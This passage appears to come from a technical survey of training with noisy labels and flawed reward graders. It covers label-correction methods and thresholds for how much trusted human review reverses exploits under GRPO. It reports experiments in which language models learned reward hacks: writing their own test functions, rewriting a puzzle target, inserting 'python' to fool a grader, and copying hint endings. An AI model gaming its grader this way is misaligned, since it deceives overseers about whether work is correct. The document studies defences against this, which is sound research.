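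The error can also drop abruptly once enough labels are trusted. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the error under flip noise was 19.4% with 0.1% of the labels trusted, 21.7% with 1%, and 2.2% with 5%. Under uniform noise with 1% trusted, the correction did slightly worse than pooling.

Trusted labels may be unnecessary when the noise is simple. Forward correction, an earlier method, estimates the corruption matrix from the noisy data alone. On CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, its error was 9.1%, practically the same as that of Gold Loss Correction with 5% trusted labels. With flip noise, its error was 38.6%, compared with 6.6% for Gold Loss Correction.

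In a more realistic test, the noisy labels came from a poorly trained network that was wrong on 60% of the CIFAR-10 images. Gold Loss Correction lowered the error from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% trusted labels and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10%. On CIFAR-100, where 93% of the noisy labels were wrong, it lowered the error only from 71.1% to 68.7% with 5% trusted labels, but from 56.9% to 40.8% with 25%. The gains were still growing at the largest trusted fractions tested.

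*Multi-Label Gold Asymmetric Loss Correction with Single-Label Regulators* (Pene, Ghiassi and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to photographs with several labels each. With 10% of the photographs trusted, randomly changing 60% of the other labels lowered the corrected model's average precision by 9.6 points and the uncorrected model's by 38.1 points.

The method's main weakness is that it uses one matrix to describe the errors on every input. In the worked example, bad patches pass 40% of the time. If that noise is question-dependent, so that bad patches always pass for 40% of the bugs and never for the others, the first network can learn which bugs these are, but averaging over the trusted patches loses this information. For a bug with leaky tests, every bad patch passes, but the second network can predict a pass rate of at most 0.9. It gets there by setting p to 1, so it classifies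 all those bad patches as good. Training directly on the trusted examples helps a little, but Hendrycks and his co-authors attribute most of the method's gains to the matrix.

### Ignoring labels or repairing them

Trusted examples can also be used to weight each noisy example by how much training on it would help on the trusted ones. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, did this at every training step. They computed a gradient for each noisy example in a small batch, which is the list of changes to the network's parameters that would reduce its error on that example, and the average gradient on the trusted examples. To get each noisy example's weight, they multiplied the two gradients parameter by parameter and added up the results. They then set negative weights to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to one.

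Suppose a network has two parameters and the trusted gradient is (2, 1). An example with gradient (1, 1) scores 3, one with (1, −1) scores 1, and one with (−1, 0) scores −2. Their weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The last example gets no weight in this step because it would have made the network worse on the trusted data. The extra calculations make training take about three times as long.

The method needs very few trusted examples. When Ren and his co-authors changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels to a single class, accuracy stopped improving after about 100 trusted images and was only about two points lower with 15. Ordinary training followed by a final round on the trusted images needed about 1,000 of them to match that accuracy. With 100 trusted images, learned weights gave an accuracy of 86.7%, against 59.5% for ordinary training. A simpler method, stopping ordinary training early and then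 fine-tuning on the same 100 images, achieved most of that gain, with an accuracy of 85.2%.

The benefit of trusted data looks even smaller with uniform noise. At 40% noise, weights learned using 1,000 trusted images gave 86.9% accuracy, while random weights, which used no trusted data, gave 86.1%. Ordinary training gave 68.0%. Random weights probably help because they make it harder for the network to memorize wrong labels. Comparing only with ordinary training can therefore credit trusted data with gains that any method of discouraging memorization would bring.

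If a picture of a dog is labeled "automobile", reweighting can at best ignore the picture, because it can't correct the label. *Meta Label Correction* (Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais, 2021) instead trains a second model to repair the labels. This model takes the picture's features and its noisy label and outputs a probability for every class, which serves as the repaired label. The main model trains on the repaired labels for a few steps and then makes predictions on the trusted set. The learner traces the error in those predictions back through the training steps and adjusts the second model to reduce it.

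Zheng and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with 1,000 trusted images, averaging accuracy over two types of noise and ten noise levels. Repairing labels reached 53.7%, Gold Loss Correction 50.5%, and Meta-Weight-Net, a later form of learned weighting, 40.0%. On CIFAR-10, repairing labels and Gold Loss Correction were nearly tied, at 86.8% and 86.6%, and Meta-Weight-Net reached 65.1%. Reweighting fell behind mainly at high noise levels, where few correct labels are left to select.

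### Results on realistic noise

Most of these experiments used noise that depends only on an image's true class. Real mistakes cluster on particular inputs, as question-dependent noise does in grading. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) compares newer methods on simulated noise that depends on the input, using 5,000 trusted CIFAR-10 images and 45,000 noisy ones. The table gives each method's best accuracy during training and, for the highest noise level, its accuracy at the end of training as well. FasTEN is a faster way of estimating a corruption matrix.

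| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise | 60% noise, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90.8 | 82.7 | 68.5 | 39.7 |
| Learned weights (Meta-Weight-Net) | 90.7 | 82.3 | 63.8 | 52.4 |
| Corruption matrix (FasTEN) | 91.2 | 85.4 | 77.1 | 61.9 |
| Lin and colleagues' label repair | 92.8 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 85.2 |

At 20% noise, the choice of method makes little difference. At 60%, learned weights gave lower peak accuracy than no correction, though they limited the damage from training too long. The corruption matrix raised peak accuracy by about nine points. When 60% of the labels were instead changed to a similar class, regardless of the image, FasTEN reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 72.0% without correction. With 60% uniform noise, it reached 82.9%, compared with 82.5%.

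Lin and colleagues repair labels with a small network that sees both the noisy label and the image's features, so the repair can vary from image to image. The trusted images have no noisy labels, so another part of the classifier predicts what those labels would have been. The repaired label is a weighted blend of the latest repair, earlier repairs and the original noisy label, with weights chosen using held-out trusted images. The blend matters most when trusted data are scarce. On CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform noise, leaving it out lowered accuracy from 50.7% to 47.1% with 5,000 trusted images, and from 43.5% to 21.5% with 1,000.

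The Clothing1M dataset lets researchers test the methods on real labeling mistakes. It contains a million pictures from shopping websites, with labels taken from the surrounding text, and a much smaller set that people labeled. Lin, Liu and Zhou report 69.2% accuracy without correction. Their method reached 78.2% with a tenth of the trusted labels, 79.9% with half and 80.2% with all of them, so the first tenth produced about four fifths of the gain.

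Progress on Clothing1M has been slow. Hendrycks and his co-authors had already reported 80.7% in 2018 with Gold Loss Correction, using a different network and training directly on the trusted pictures. When Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais ran Gold Loss Correction with their own network and procedure, it reached only 73.7%, while their label repair method reached 75.8%. The seven-point difference between two runs of the same method is larger than most differences between methods, so a small lead is weak evidence that one way of using trusted labels is better than another.

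Some recent methods use no trusted labels. *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) gives each training example an adjustable trust score, which sets how much of the training target comes from the given label and how much from the model's own prediction. Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorize individual mistakes, so an example's score falls if the model's early predictions differ from its label. On skin images with half the labels randomly changed, accuracy at the end of training was 79.3%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary training. But Moturu and colleagues tested only uniformly random errors. A network can learn a consistent error early, as it would any other pattern. It would then predict the wrong label, the score would stay high, and only outside information could expose the error.

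### How few human labels are enough?

Developers now often have a language model write both the questions and the answers in their training data. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) measured how much human-written data such a dataset still needs. They used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about a text. They gave GPT-3.5 each text with three human-written examples and had it write a new claim or question with its answer. Ashok and May then fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on mixtures of human and synthetic examples, keeping the total number fixed.

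On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples did little harm, but replacing the last 10% did a lot. The table gives a closer look at the highest replacement percentages on the question-answering datasets, with 5,000 training examples in total and scores averaged over three runs. The score is BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer.

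| Dataset | No human examples | 125 human examples (2.5%) | 250 human examples (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 19.1 | 38.4 | 30.3 |
| FairytaleQA | 28.4 | 36.9 | 38.8 |
| QAConv | 35.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 |
| ROPES | 59.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |

The first 125 human examples helped on every dataset, and the next 125 added little or nothing. Scores on CoQA fell when those were added, but they varied widely between runs. The same pattern held with 75 human examples out of 3,000. With 25 out of 1,000, the results were less stable, and in a few cases the human examples didn't help.

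Ashok and May also estimated how many synthetic examples it would take to match 200 extra human ones. For WANLI, a dataset of claims, they estimated about 17,000, so human examples would be cheaper unless each cost more than about 85 times as much as a synthetic one. For FEVER, another claims dataset, the median estimate was only 237, because the model had nearly stopped improving. The average estimate for FairytaleQA was about 280,000. Ashok and May advise against taking that figure literally, since it comes from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data.

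These gains are much larger than the averaging formula would lead us to expect. Pooling 2.5% trusted data with 97.5% proxy data still leaves 95% of the squared error that bias causes. One likely reason is that Llama 3 could already answer many of the questions and mostly had to learn what kind of answer each dataset required. The synthetic answers were longer than the human ones, which lowers a score based on wording. On CoQA, going from 90% to 100% synthetic data cut exact matches from 36.2% to 13.6%. Two looser scores depend on whether one answer contains the other. One fell from 50.2% to 26.0% while the other stayed at 58.2%, as it would if many answers were right but too long. The form of the answers can't be the whole explanation, because human examples also helped with checking claims, where the model only has to decide between true and false.

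The benefit of a very small human share also disappeared when the test questions came from a different dataset. Ashok and May trained models on two sets of claims and tested them on a third, WANLI. As the synthetic share rose from zero to 100% in steps of 25 points, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.6%, 65.9%, 64.8% and 64.4%. Replacing the last quarter of the human data lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. If trusted verdicts behave similarly, a few reviews of patches to one program may help much less with patches to another.

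## What share of trusted reward is enough to reverse an exploit?

Unlike a classifier trained on noisy labels, a policy influences which scores are wrong, because it writes the outputs that the grader scores. If exploits pass the software company's tests more reliably than honest patches do, training on the tests alone will gradually replace honest patches with exploits. Training on the engineers' verdicts pushes the policy back toward honest patches. Rad and colleagues have a simple model of GRPO that predicts which way a grader pushes the policy, and it extends easily to a mixture of two graders.

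### How a grader's errors steer the policy

In the model, every output for a given input is either good or bad, and p is the policy's probability of producing a bad one. On average, good outputs earn J more reward than bad ones, where J is the grader's Youden's index. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ, so in a large group the average advantage of good outputs is J/σ higher than that of bad ones.

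To see how this gap changes p, it helps to follow the log-odds of a bad output, ln(p/(1 − p)). Each sampled output changes the log-odds by its advantage times a factor, which is 1 − p for a bad output and −p for a good one. Bad outputs appear with probability p and good ones with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is −η p(1 − p) J/σ, where η is the learning rate. A small change in the log-odds changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives

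dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

As long as the policy produces both kinds of output, everything on the right except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, bad outputs die out, and if it is negative, they take over. If J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall.

The size of J affects only the speed. Halving J roughly doubles the number of steps needed for the same progress. The doubling is approximate because grading errors also change σ. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, notes that the speed is exactly proportional to J only when training doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

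With a KL penalty, the policy instead settles at an intermediate p, which is below the reference model's share of bad outputs if J is positive and above it if J is negative. If the penalty is strong and J is barely positive, the policy ends up with nearly as many bad outputs as the reference model.

### The Python experiment

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program the model wrote through a test suite, then randomly flipped some of the results. Training used groups of eight programs and no KL penalty, and lasted 1,410 steps. The table shows the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first attempt, averaged over five runs.

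| J | Bad programs rewarded | Good programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The boundary is where the model predicts. The experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one, and some other experiments have found lasting losses.

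At J = 0.3, rewarding bad programs did more harm than rejecting good ones. In the formula, σ can explain this difference. When only 13% of programs are good, σ is about 0.44 if the grader wrongly rewards 70% of the bad ones, but 0.19 if it wrongly rejects 70% of the good ones. Learning should therefore start about 2.3 times as fast when the grader's errors are rejections. Late in training, the formula predicts that rejecting good outputs slows learning more. The share of bad outputs falls as 1/t² if the grader never rejects a good one, but only as 1/t if it sometimes does.

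The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than the slow decline the formula suggests for such a small negative index. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing models wrote longer answers. Training cut these off at the length limit and gave them no reward, which would have pushed J down further.

### A threshold for two graders

The flipped test results were random noise, which affects all bad programs equally. An exploit is different because it passes while most bad patches fail. Suppose an exploit always passes the company's tests, while honest patches for a certain bug pass 80% of the time because some tests check details missing from the bug report. For distinguishing honest patches from the exploit, the tests have an index of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2.

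The tests' overall index can hide this. If ordinary bad patches always fail and exploits make up 5% of bad patches, the overall index is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75, and training looks safe. But training removes the ordinary failures and leaves the exploits, and once exploits make up more than 80% of bad patches, the overall index is negative too.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record looks the same whether all the accepted outputs are correct or some are exploits, so more test results can't solve the problem. No method that relies on this record alone can guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer correct outputs. The policy therefore needs some trusted signal.

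Rad and colleagues consider one grader at a time, but extending their model to two takes one more step. Let a trusted grader with index Jt score a random fraction f of the outputs, while the proxy, with index Jp, scores the rest. The chance that a good output gets a reward is then a weighted average of the two graders' rates, and the same is true for a bad output. The index of the mixture is therefore

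J = f Jt + (1 − f) Jp.

If Jp is negative, the mixture favors good outputs when

f > −Jp / (Jt − Jp).

With Jp at −0.2 and perfect reviewers (Jt = 1), the threshold is 0.2/1.2, so the engineers must grade more than 16.7% of the patches. If reviewers' mistakes lower Jt to 0.6, the engineers must grade more than 25%.

The company could also make each verdict count w times as much as a test result. This replaces Jt with wJt in the formula, so the threshold for perfect reviewers with w = 5 is 0.2/5.2, or 3.8%. At that threshold, the verdicts carry 16.7% of the total weight, the same share as when every grade counted equally. In this model, the trusted weight, 1 − α, has to cross a fixed threshold, and the company can reach it by adding verdicts or by giving each one more weight.

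| Proxy's index | Perfect reviewers | Reviewers with Jt = 0.6 | Perfect reviewers, weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9.1% | 14.3% | 2.0% |
| −0.2 | 16.7% | 25.0% | 3.8% |
| −0.5 | 33.3% | 45.5% | 9.1% |
| −0.9 | 47.4% | 60.0% | 15.3% |

The company's engineers review only 2% of patches, so with Jp at −0.2, each verdict would have to count about ten times as much as a test result. Setting α to 0.5 would be more than enough, because it makes each verdict count 49 times as much.

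Barely crossing the threshold helps little, because the mixture's index is then close to zero. With perfect reviewers and equal weights, reviewing 20% of patches gives an index of 0.04, while reviewing half gives 0.4. The company also has to estimate Jp. If it measures the honest pass rate on ten patches, the standard error is about 0.13, and changing Jp by that much could move the threshold as low as 7% or as high as 25%.

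### Hard problems need more review

The example assumes that honest patches are always correct. On a hard bug, most honest attempts are wrong, so even a perfect reviewer rarely rewards them. Reviewing patches that have already failed the tests also adds little.

Let a be the chance that an honest attempt is correct and passes, and let f be the fraction of passing patches that the engineers review, chosen at random. An honest attempt earns a on average. An exploit earns 1 if it isn't reviewed and 0 if it is, so its average is 1 − f. Honest attempts therefore earn more than exploits only if f > 1 − a. The engineers have to review over 20% of passing patches when honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, but over 95% when they succeed 5% of the time. GRPO compares outputs for the same input, so the company has to meet the threshold separately on each bug.

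Punishing exploits lowers the threshold. If a caught exploit earns −k instead of 0, the condition becomes f > (1 − a)/(1 + k). Setting k = 1 halves the required share of reviews.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tried this on programming problems from LeetCode, a coding practice site. The model, Qwen3-4B, could cheat by writing its own test function, which the proxy grader then ran. They started with a policy that cheated in 24% of its outputs and trained it for another 40 steps. The trusted grader, a full test suite, checked a random third of the passing outputs. A caught exploit scored as far below an ordinary failure as a passing answer scored above it, so k was 1. In the last ten steps, exploits made up 46% to 56% of outputs across three runs, compared with 53% without checks.

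This may be because, under the formula with f = 1/3 and k = 1, cheating still earns more on average wherever honest attempts succeed less than a third of the time. When Li and colleagues kept the penalty and the one-third budget but checked whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passing outputs, cheating nearly disappeared within about ten steps.

Even checking every passing output didn't reliably stop exploits without a penalty for the ones caught. In three runs where the trusted grader treated a caught exploit like any other failure, the cheating rates late in training were 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4%. If no honest attempt in a group succeeds, catching every exploit gives all the attempts the same reward, so the model has nothing to learn from. With the penalty, checking every passing output eliminated passing exploits.

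### When a larger reward replaces more reviews

The 3.8% threshold depends on the extra weight surviving GRPO's normalization, and often it doesn't. Multiplying one verdict's reward by five also increases the group's standard deviation, by which GRPO then divides. Li and colleagues prove that in a group of eight, no penalty, however large, can push an output's advantage below about −2.47. (They calculate the standard deviation with a slightly different formula from the one used earlier, which would give −2.65.)

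In one example, a group has four exploits and four honest failures, and the grader catches one exploit. With a very large penalty, the caught exploit's advantage is −2.42, but the other three exploits each get +0.59, more than the +0.17 that each honest failure gets. The penalty lowers the group's mean so much that every other response has a positive advantage, so most of the exploits become more likely.

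Another set of LeetCode runs compared checking more often with punishing more heavily, again starting with the groups that had the fewest passing outputs. The table gives the share of exploits late in training.

| Passing outputs checked | Correction | Late exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Standard penalty | 0.1% and 0.3% (two runs) |
| 10% | Standard penalty | 40.2% and 45.0% (two runs) |
| 10% | Penalty four times as large | 10.2% and rising |
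| 10% | Change in advantages multiplied by 3.1 | 0.04% |

The larger penalty cut exploits to about 2% midway through the run, but they then returned and reached 44.9% within ten steps when training continued. Multiplying the change in advantages by 3.1 worked because Li and colleagues applied the factor after normalization. Only one run tested this method, but it suggests that a company that wants its verdicts to count more should weight the advantages instead of the rewards.

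Giving verdicts extra weight also makes the reward noisier. Verdicts carry a fifth of the total weight whether engineers review 20% of patches at equal weight or 4.8% at five times the weight, but in the second case an honest patch's reward occasionally jumps to 5. With Jp at −0.2 and perfect reviewers, the policy then has to write about 2.4 times as many patches for the difference between honest code and exploits to be equally clear, though the engineers still review fewer patches in total.

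Noise can also leave the policy less capable. Li and colleagues ran a second experiment on Countdown-Code, a number puzzle in which the model can cheat by rewriting the target. They checked 28% of passing outputs and raised the penalty so that the average result matched checking everything. They didn't divide by the standard deviation, so that normalization wouldn't cancel the penalty. Exploits fell below 1%, but the policy solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles than a comparison policy trained with the standard penalty and the same checking rate, where checks started with the groups that had the fewest passing outputs. Checking every passing output gave accuracy within about two points of the comparison policy's, so the loss came from the randomness of the large, rare corrections.

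### When one grader scores the whole group

The 16.7% threshold also assumes that reviewed and unreviewed patches are randomly mixed within each group, and that the policy can't tell which ones the engineers will review and behave differently on those. It may be more convenient to give the engineers all the patches for some bugs and leave the other bugs entirely to the tests. If training doesn't divide by the standard deviation, this makes no difference to the average update, as Li and colleagues prove. With the division, the two graders' groups have different standard deviations, σt and σp, and the condition becomes

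f Jt/σt + (1 − f) Jp/σp > 0.

The threshold depends on how common exploits are, because both standard deviations do. The thresholds below are for the running example with perfect reviewers and large groups.

| Exploits' share of patches | Groups the engineers must review |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 13.5% |
| 50% | 25.0% |
| 90% | 30.0% |

When exploits are rare, the few that appear in a reviewed group get very negative advantages. When exploits are common, the few honest patches that fail the tests get very negative advantages in the unreviewed groups, so the test reward favors exploits more strongly. Whether reviewing a fixed share of groups works can therefore depend on how common exploits are at the start. If the engineers review 20% of groups, exploits die out if they start below about 27% of patches and take over if they start above that.

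Raising the reward doesn't help here, because multiplying every reward in a group by five also multiplies the standard deviation by five, so the advantages stay the same.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested both ways of sharing the grading in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract decimals, with a grader that also accepted any answer containing the word "python". Two models learned to write Python-like code and make up its result. Their accuracy fell to 2% or less, compared with 86% and 94% when they were trained with an accurate grader.

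In one set of runs, the trick worked only some of the time, which amounts to checking a random share of the answers that used it. When the trick worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. One model headed toward collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trick worked half the time, the models didn't learn it, and training was nearly normal.

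In another set of runs, the accurate grader scored all the answers on only some training steps. Using it on one step in ten only slowed the collapse. Using it on every other step prevented the collapse, but in most cases the models kept writing "python" and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The flawed grader then accepted every answer, so the models learned only from the accurate grader's steps.

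When half the grading is accurate, each kind of answer earns the same average reward under either arrangement, so the different results must come from how training handles the rewards, such as the normalization or the order of the steps. Spreading the reviews within groups looks safer once exploits are common.

### Exploits that start at zero, and ties

The factor p² in the formula means that training can't reinforce an exploit the policy never tries. Egashira and colleagues saw this with another model, which never wrote "python" during training and learned about as well as it did with the accurate grader. But a small share of cheating examples may be enough to introduce an exploit. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments on Countdown-Code, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the models began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

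The factor (1 − p)² creates the opposite problem. Once the policy stops producing honest patches for a bug, the engineers have none to reward, so the trusted reward has to be introduced before that happens.

The threshold is also too low when exploits and correct outputs earn the same proxy reward. Jp is then zero, so the formula implies that any amount of trusted reward is enough to reverse the exploit. Moya and colleagues created such a tie by training a small language model to replace digits according to a rule, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying it. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

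This can happen because a model's outputs share parameters, so an update that makes accepted answers more likely can favor one kind of accepted answer over another. Moya and colleagues show that part of this effect grows with the exploits' share of accepted answers. In a simpler simulation with exact updates, correctness rose throughout when exploits started at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the beginning at 50%.

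Trusted feedback has to outweigh this pressure as well as the proxy's bias. In the digit task, checking a random quarter of the accepted answers was enough to reach 95.2% correct, compared with 97.2% from checking all of them. Moya and colleagues used the checks to estimate which change to the model would make exploits less likely, and removed the part of that change that would have affected how often the grader accepted the model's answers, so they did more than simply mix the two rewards.

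## How much reward noise do language models tolerate in practice?

According to Rad and colleagues, a flawed grader still improves the policy as long as its Youden's index is above zero. Experiments in 2025 suggested that some language models get better at mathematics even when training rewards wrong answers or random ones, though a 2026 reply found that many of the "wrong" answers had been right. If the 2025 results held in general, it would hardly matter how a company used its scarce expert verdicts.

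### Gains from wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, separately on each of five rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems. The table shows how much each reward raised that score after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain (percentage points) |
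|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | The untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong | The model's most common answer, only on questions where it was marked wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, half the time | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

The random and wrong rewards nearly always left the scores of Llama and OLMo models flat or lower. Even for the Qwen model, accurate rewards worked clearly better than the others on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed its score there by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

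Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems. For a random share of the questions, they flipped the rewards for all four attempts, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. With 40% of questions flipped, the model's MATH-500 score rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% for accurate rewards. At 50%, training collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B tolerated the flips less well.

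The 67-point gain from such bad rewards is counted from a misleading starting score of 5%. Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% for the same untrained model on the same test, so much of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in the expected form. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar concern about *Spurious Rewards*, comparing its scores with official and standardized ones.

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues gives a better baseline. They rewarded phrases such as "first I need to" without checking the answer, and the score peaked at 70.2% before falling as the model's reasoning grew too long. Accurate rewards added only 5.6 points to that peak, and training with 40% of rewards flipped achieved about a third of that gain. The fraction is rough because these are peak scores, but it makes the noisy rewards look less effective than the direct comparison of 72.0% with noise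 and 75.9% without.

### Why random rewards can help

The gains from random rewards are surprising because GRPO's advantages then average zero, so the policy would be expected to drift without direction. Shao and colleagues trace the gains to *clipping*, a rule that limits how much an update can change the probability of each token, or piece of text. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.02 can rise only to 0.024. A token with probability 0.85 could rise to 1.02, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the upper limit never restrains it. Clipping therefore tends to reinforce outputs the model was already likely to produce. When the researchers turned it off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others.

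One such habit helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and those answers were more accurate than the rest. Training on random rewards raised that share to as much as 95.6%. Making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

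The model may also have seen some of the test questions before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested random, inverted and wrong-answer rewards on a set of calculations designed to rule this out, and only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the gains from spurious rewards to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it treats every question the model answered correctly only after training as leaked, which assumes part of its conclusion. Chen et al. argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that spurious rewards can help even without leaked questions.

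In a February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models without a real improvement in ability. A developer who tests a proxy reward on one of these models could easily credit it with a gain that almost any reward would have produced.

### Correct answers among the wrong ones

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the supposedly wrong answers from *Spurious Rewards*. In a random sample of 20, eight were actually right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the answer key, and sometimes the checker failed to recognize a correct answer in a different format.

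The researchers then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each problem. They compared the supposedly wrong answers against these lists, first with a symbolic checker and then with a GPT-5 judge. They refined the judge's instructions after inspecting its mistakes. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems. They found no errors in a final sample of 100, so the judge's error rate is probably below 3%.

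When Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers, it scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on clean data. Its scores also dropped by 10.0 points on problems from the AIME competition and 8.5 points on problems from the AMC. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. When Zhu and Kang mixed right and wrong answers, the drop grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 points with all wrong.

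They also tested the effect of real mistakes, using BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. One researcher reviewed each of 600 sampled examples and corrected any errors, and another checked the corrections. They changed 372 of the 600, or 62%. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. The researchers also corrected the test set so that its errors wouldn't distort the comparison.

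In the original experiment, 16.4% of the "wrong" answers were actually correct, and training on the full set came within 5.0 points of training on accurate answers. Without those correct answers, the gap was 9.0 points, which suggests that they may have recovered 4 of the 9 points.

However, the two gaps come from different teams' runs, and the mixtures that Zhu and Kang tested suggest a smaller effect. If the loss rises linearly from 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong to 9.8 points with all of them wrong, making 16.4% of the answers correct recovers only about 1.5 points. The hidden correct answers were also unusual as trusted labels because each was already the model's most common answer to its question. They mostly confirmed that answer, whereas an expert's labels could also correct the model's usual mistakes.

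The hidden correct answers also can't explain the gains from random rewards, which used no labels, or the results with flipped rewards, which came from other data. Zhu and Kang object to flipping rewards at random because most real checkers are deterministic, so they make the same error each time they see the same answer.

### A flipped reward and a wrong answer key

The two sides measured similar drops in performance, even though their conclusions differ more. Lv and colleagues found a drop of 3.8 points when they flipped 40% of the rewards, and Zhu and Kang found a drop of somewhat over 3 points on MATH-500 when half the answers were wrong. But flipped rewards and wrong answers affect training differently, and the difference matters more when errors are common.

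Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gets it right twice. Under GRPO, accurate rewards give the right answers an advantage of +1.73. If all eight rewards are flipped, that advantage becomes −1.73. If this happens 40% of the time, the average advantage is 0.6 × 1.73 − 0.4 × 1.73, or +0.35. Training still favors the right answer, but only a fifth as strongly as it would with accurate rewards.

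If the answer key contains the common wrong answer, the four attempts that match it get +1, and the other four, including the right ones, get −1. This happens every time the question comes up, so more attempts only reinforce the mistake.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions, which differs from using a wrong answer key because a flip rewards all wrong answers equally, while a wrong key rewards only one of them. Their model also probably didn't see any question twice, since the 150 steps they plot, at 128 questions per step, cover at most 19,200 of the 57,000 questions. Zhu and Kang went through their data three times, and their wrong answers were ones the model already favored. Their model earned 149% more reward on those answers than on clean data, and its outputs became less varied.

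Some wrong answer keys do less damage because the model never gives the answer they contain. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call these *inactive* labels. Every attempt earns zero reward, so the model learns nothing from the question. An *active* wrong label is an answer the model sometimes gives, which training then reinforces.

Even inactive labels can reduce accuracy when data are scarce. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 24.8% on six math benchmarks before training, on 800 problems. It reached 44.5% with 10% inactive labels but only 36.1% with 50%. They then replaced a label with the model's majority answer if that answer stayed the same and became more common during training. This raised the score with 50% inactive labels to 44.9% without any trusted labels.

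A label can also do harm even if it has no effect on training most of the time. When Zhu and Kang used random answers as labels, such as an integer between 1 and 1,000, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This may be partly because GRPO gives a large advantage to a lone success. A single chance match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87.

### When correct labels outweigh wrong ones

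Correct labels can help on mislabeled questions too, because learning to solve one problem often helps with another. Yang and colleagues estimate how much help is enough. Let ρ be the share of wrong labels, and let G_c and G_n be the average size of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labeled questions. Let γ measure how strongly an update on a correctly labeled question also favors the right answer to a mislabeled one. Early in training, right answers gain ground on mislabeled questions if

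γ(1 − ρ)G_c > ρG_n.

The left side is the help from correctly labeled questions, and the right side is the pull of the wrong labels. If G_c and G_n are equal, the highest tolerable share of wrong labels is γ/(1 + γ). This limit is 50% when γ is 1 and 20% when γ is 0.25. A company whose bugs have little in common would therefore need correct verdicts on a larger share of those bugs.

The result also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. This assumption fails by design in *Spurious Rewards*, where each wrong label was the model's most common answer.

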